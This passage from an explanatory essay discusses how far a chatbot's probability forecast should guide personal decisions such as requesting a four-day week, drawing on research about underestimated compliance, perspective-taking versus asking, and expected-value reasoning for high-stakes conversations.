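If the forecast made the user apologetic, and her manner cut her chance from 45% to 30%, a forecast of 25% would look only five points too low, although it was 20 points too low before it affected her behaviour. In 2025, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed the medical version of this problem and showed that a model can still separate high-risk from low-risk patients after doctors start using it, even though its use harms some of them. For instance, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with poor forecasts,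 those patients do badly, and the model appears to have been right.

### People say yes more often than expected

A low estimate of the chance that someone will agree to a request deserves particular suspicion, because people tend to underestimate how often others say yes. In a 2008 study by Francis Flynn and Vanessa Lake, students who were about to ask strangers for help overestimated how many they would have to approach to get a certain number of yeses.

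| Request | Yeses needed | People they expected to ask | People they had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a questionnaire | 5 | About 20 | About 10 |
| Lend a mobile phone | 3 | About 10 | About 6 |
| Walk with them to a campus gym | 1 | About 7 | Just over 2 |

For the questionnaire, the students expected about one person in four to agree, but about half did. That is close to the gap between 25% and 45% in the user's example. Flynn and Lake argue that people who need help think about how much the favour will burden the other person and overlook how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face.

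The finding has held up well. By 2016, when the psychologist Vanessa Bohns reviewed this research, participants had made requests of more than 14,000 strangers. But the effect was weaker when people asked friends, and it reversed for email. In a 2017 study by Mahdi Roghanizad and Bohns, people who emailed strangers expected far more of them to agree than actually did. So if the user does ask her manager, she should probably do it in person.

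The favours in these experiments were small, whereas a manager who approves a four-day week has to reorganise the work for months. He is also used to turning down requests. The experiments therefore don't show that the user's chances are better than she thinks, but they do suggest that her description, and so the forecast based on it, may be too gloomy. The chatbot could also be too optimistic, as GPT-5 was when it predicted that people would be more accommodating than they were.

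People may agree partly because refusing is awkward, which is another reason for caution about a high rate of agreement. A friend who agrees to lend money for that reason may resent it later. A single percentage can estimate whether he will agree or whether he will be happy to, but not both.

### Asking instead of predicting

The user could skip the forecast and find out what her manager thinks. In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley compared imagining another person's perspective with asking for it. Most of the experiments tested whether people judged someone more accurately after trying to see things from that person's point of view. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a partner's preferences.

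Imagining the other person's perspective made people slightly less accurate overall and sometimes more confident. In the final experiment, letting people talk to the other person about the topic before predicting that person's answers improved accuracy.

A chatbot that forecasts from the user's description gets no information from her manager, so using it is closer to imagining his answer than to asking him. She could ask him, "How do you feel about people working four days?" before she makes a formal request. Suppose his answer reliably shows what he would decide, and the awkwardness of asking is a loss of *c* to her. She then makes the request only if he would agree, so the conversation is worth 10p − c.

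| Chance of a yes | Ask formally now | Sound him out first, if c = 0.5 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.25 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 45% | 1.75 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 73% | 5.95 | 6.8 | 0 |

Sounding him out is the best choice in every row, so she doesn't need to know which forecast is right. At 25% and 45%, it remains the best choice as long as the downside of the conversation is less than 2.5. His answer will be less reliable than this assumes. He may approve of four-day weeks in general but not for her job, or he may not know what he thinks until he sees a plan. She might learn more, with less downside, from a colleague who has already asked or from the company's written policy.

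Asking the other person can itself be dangerous. Someone who wonders how a violent partner would react to talk of separation, or how a parent would react to learning that their child is gay, can't raise the subject and then take it back. If a bad reaction would do 49 times as much harm as a good one would do good, speaking up makes sense only when the chance of a good reaction is above 98%. Forecasts of 97% and 99% would then lead to opposite decisions, so small differences matter far more than they do for a four-day week. By the sample-size formula used earlier, telling 98% from 99% takes about 750 comparable outcomes, and no chatbot developer is known to have collected them. A person in that position needs a way to stay safe if the forecast is wrong, and a domestic violence service or a trusted relative can help with that.
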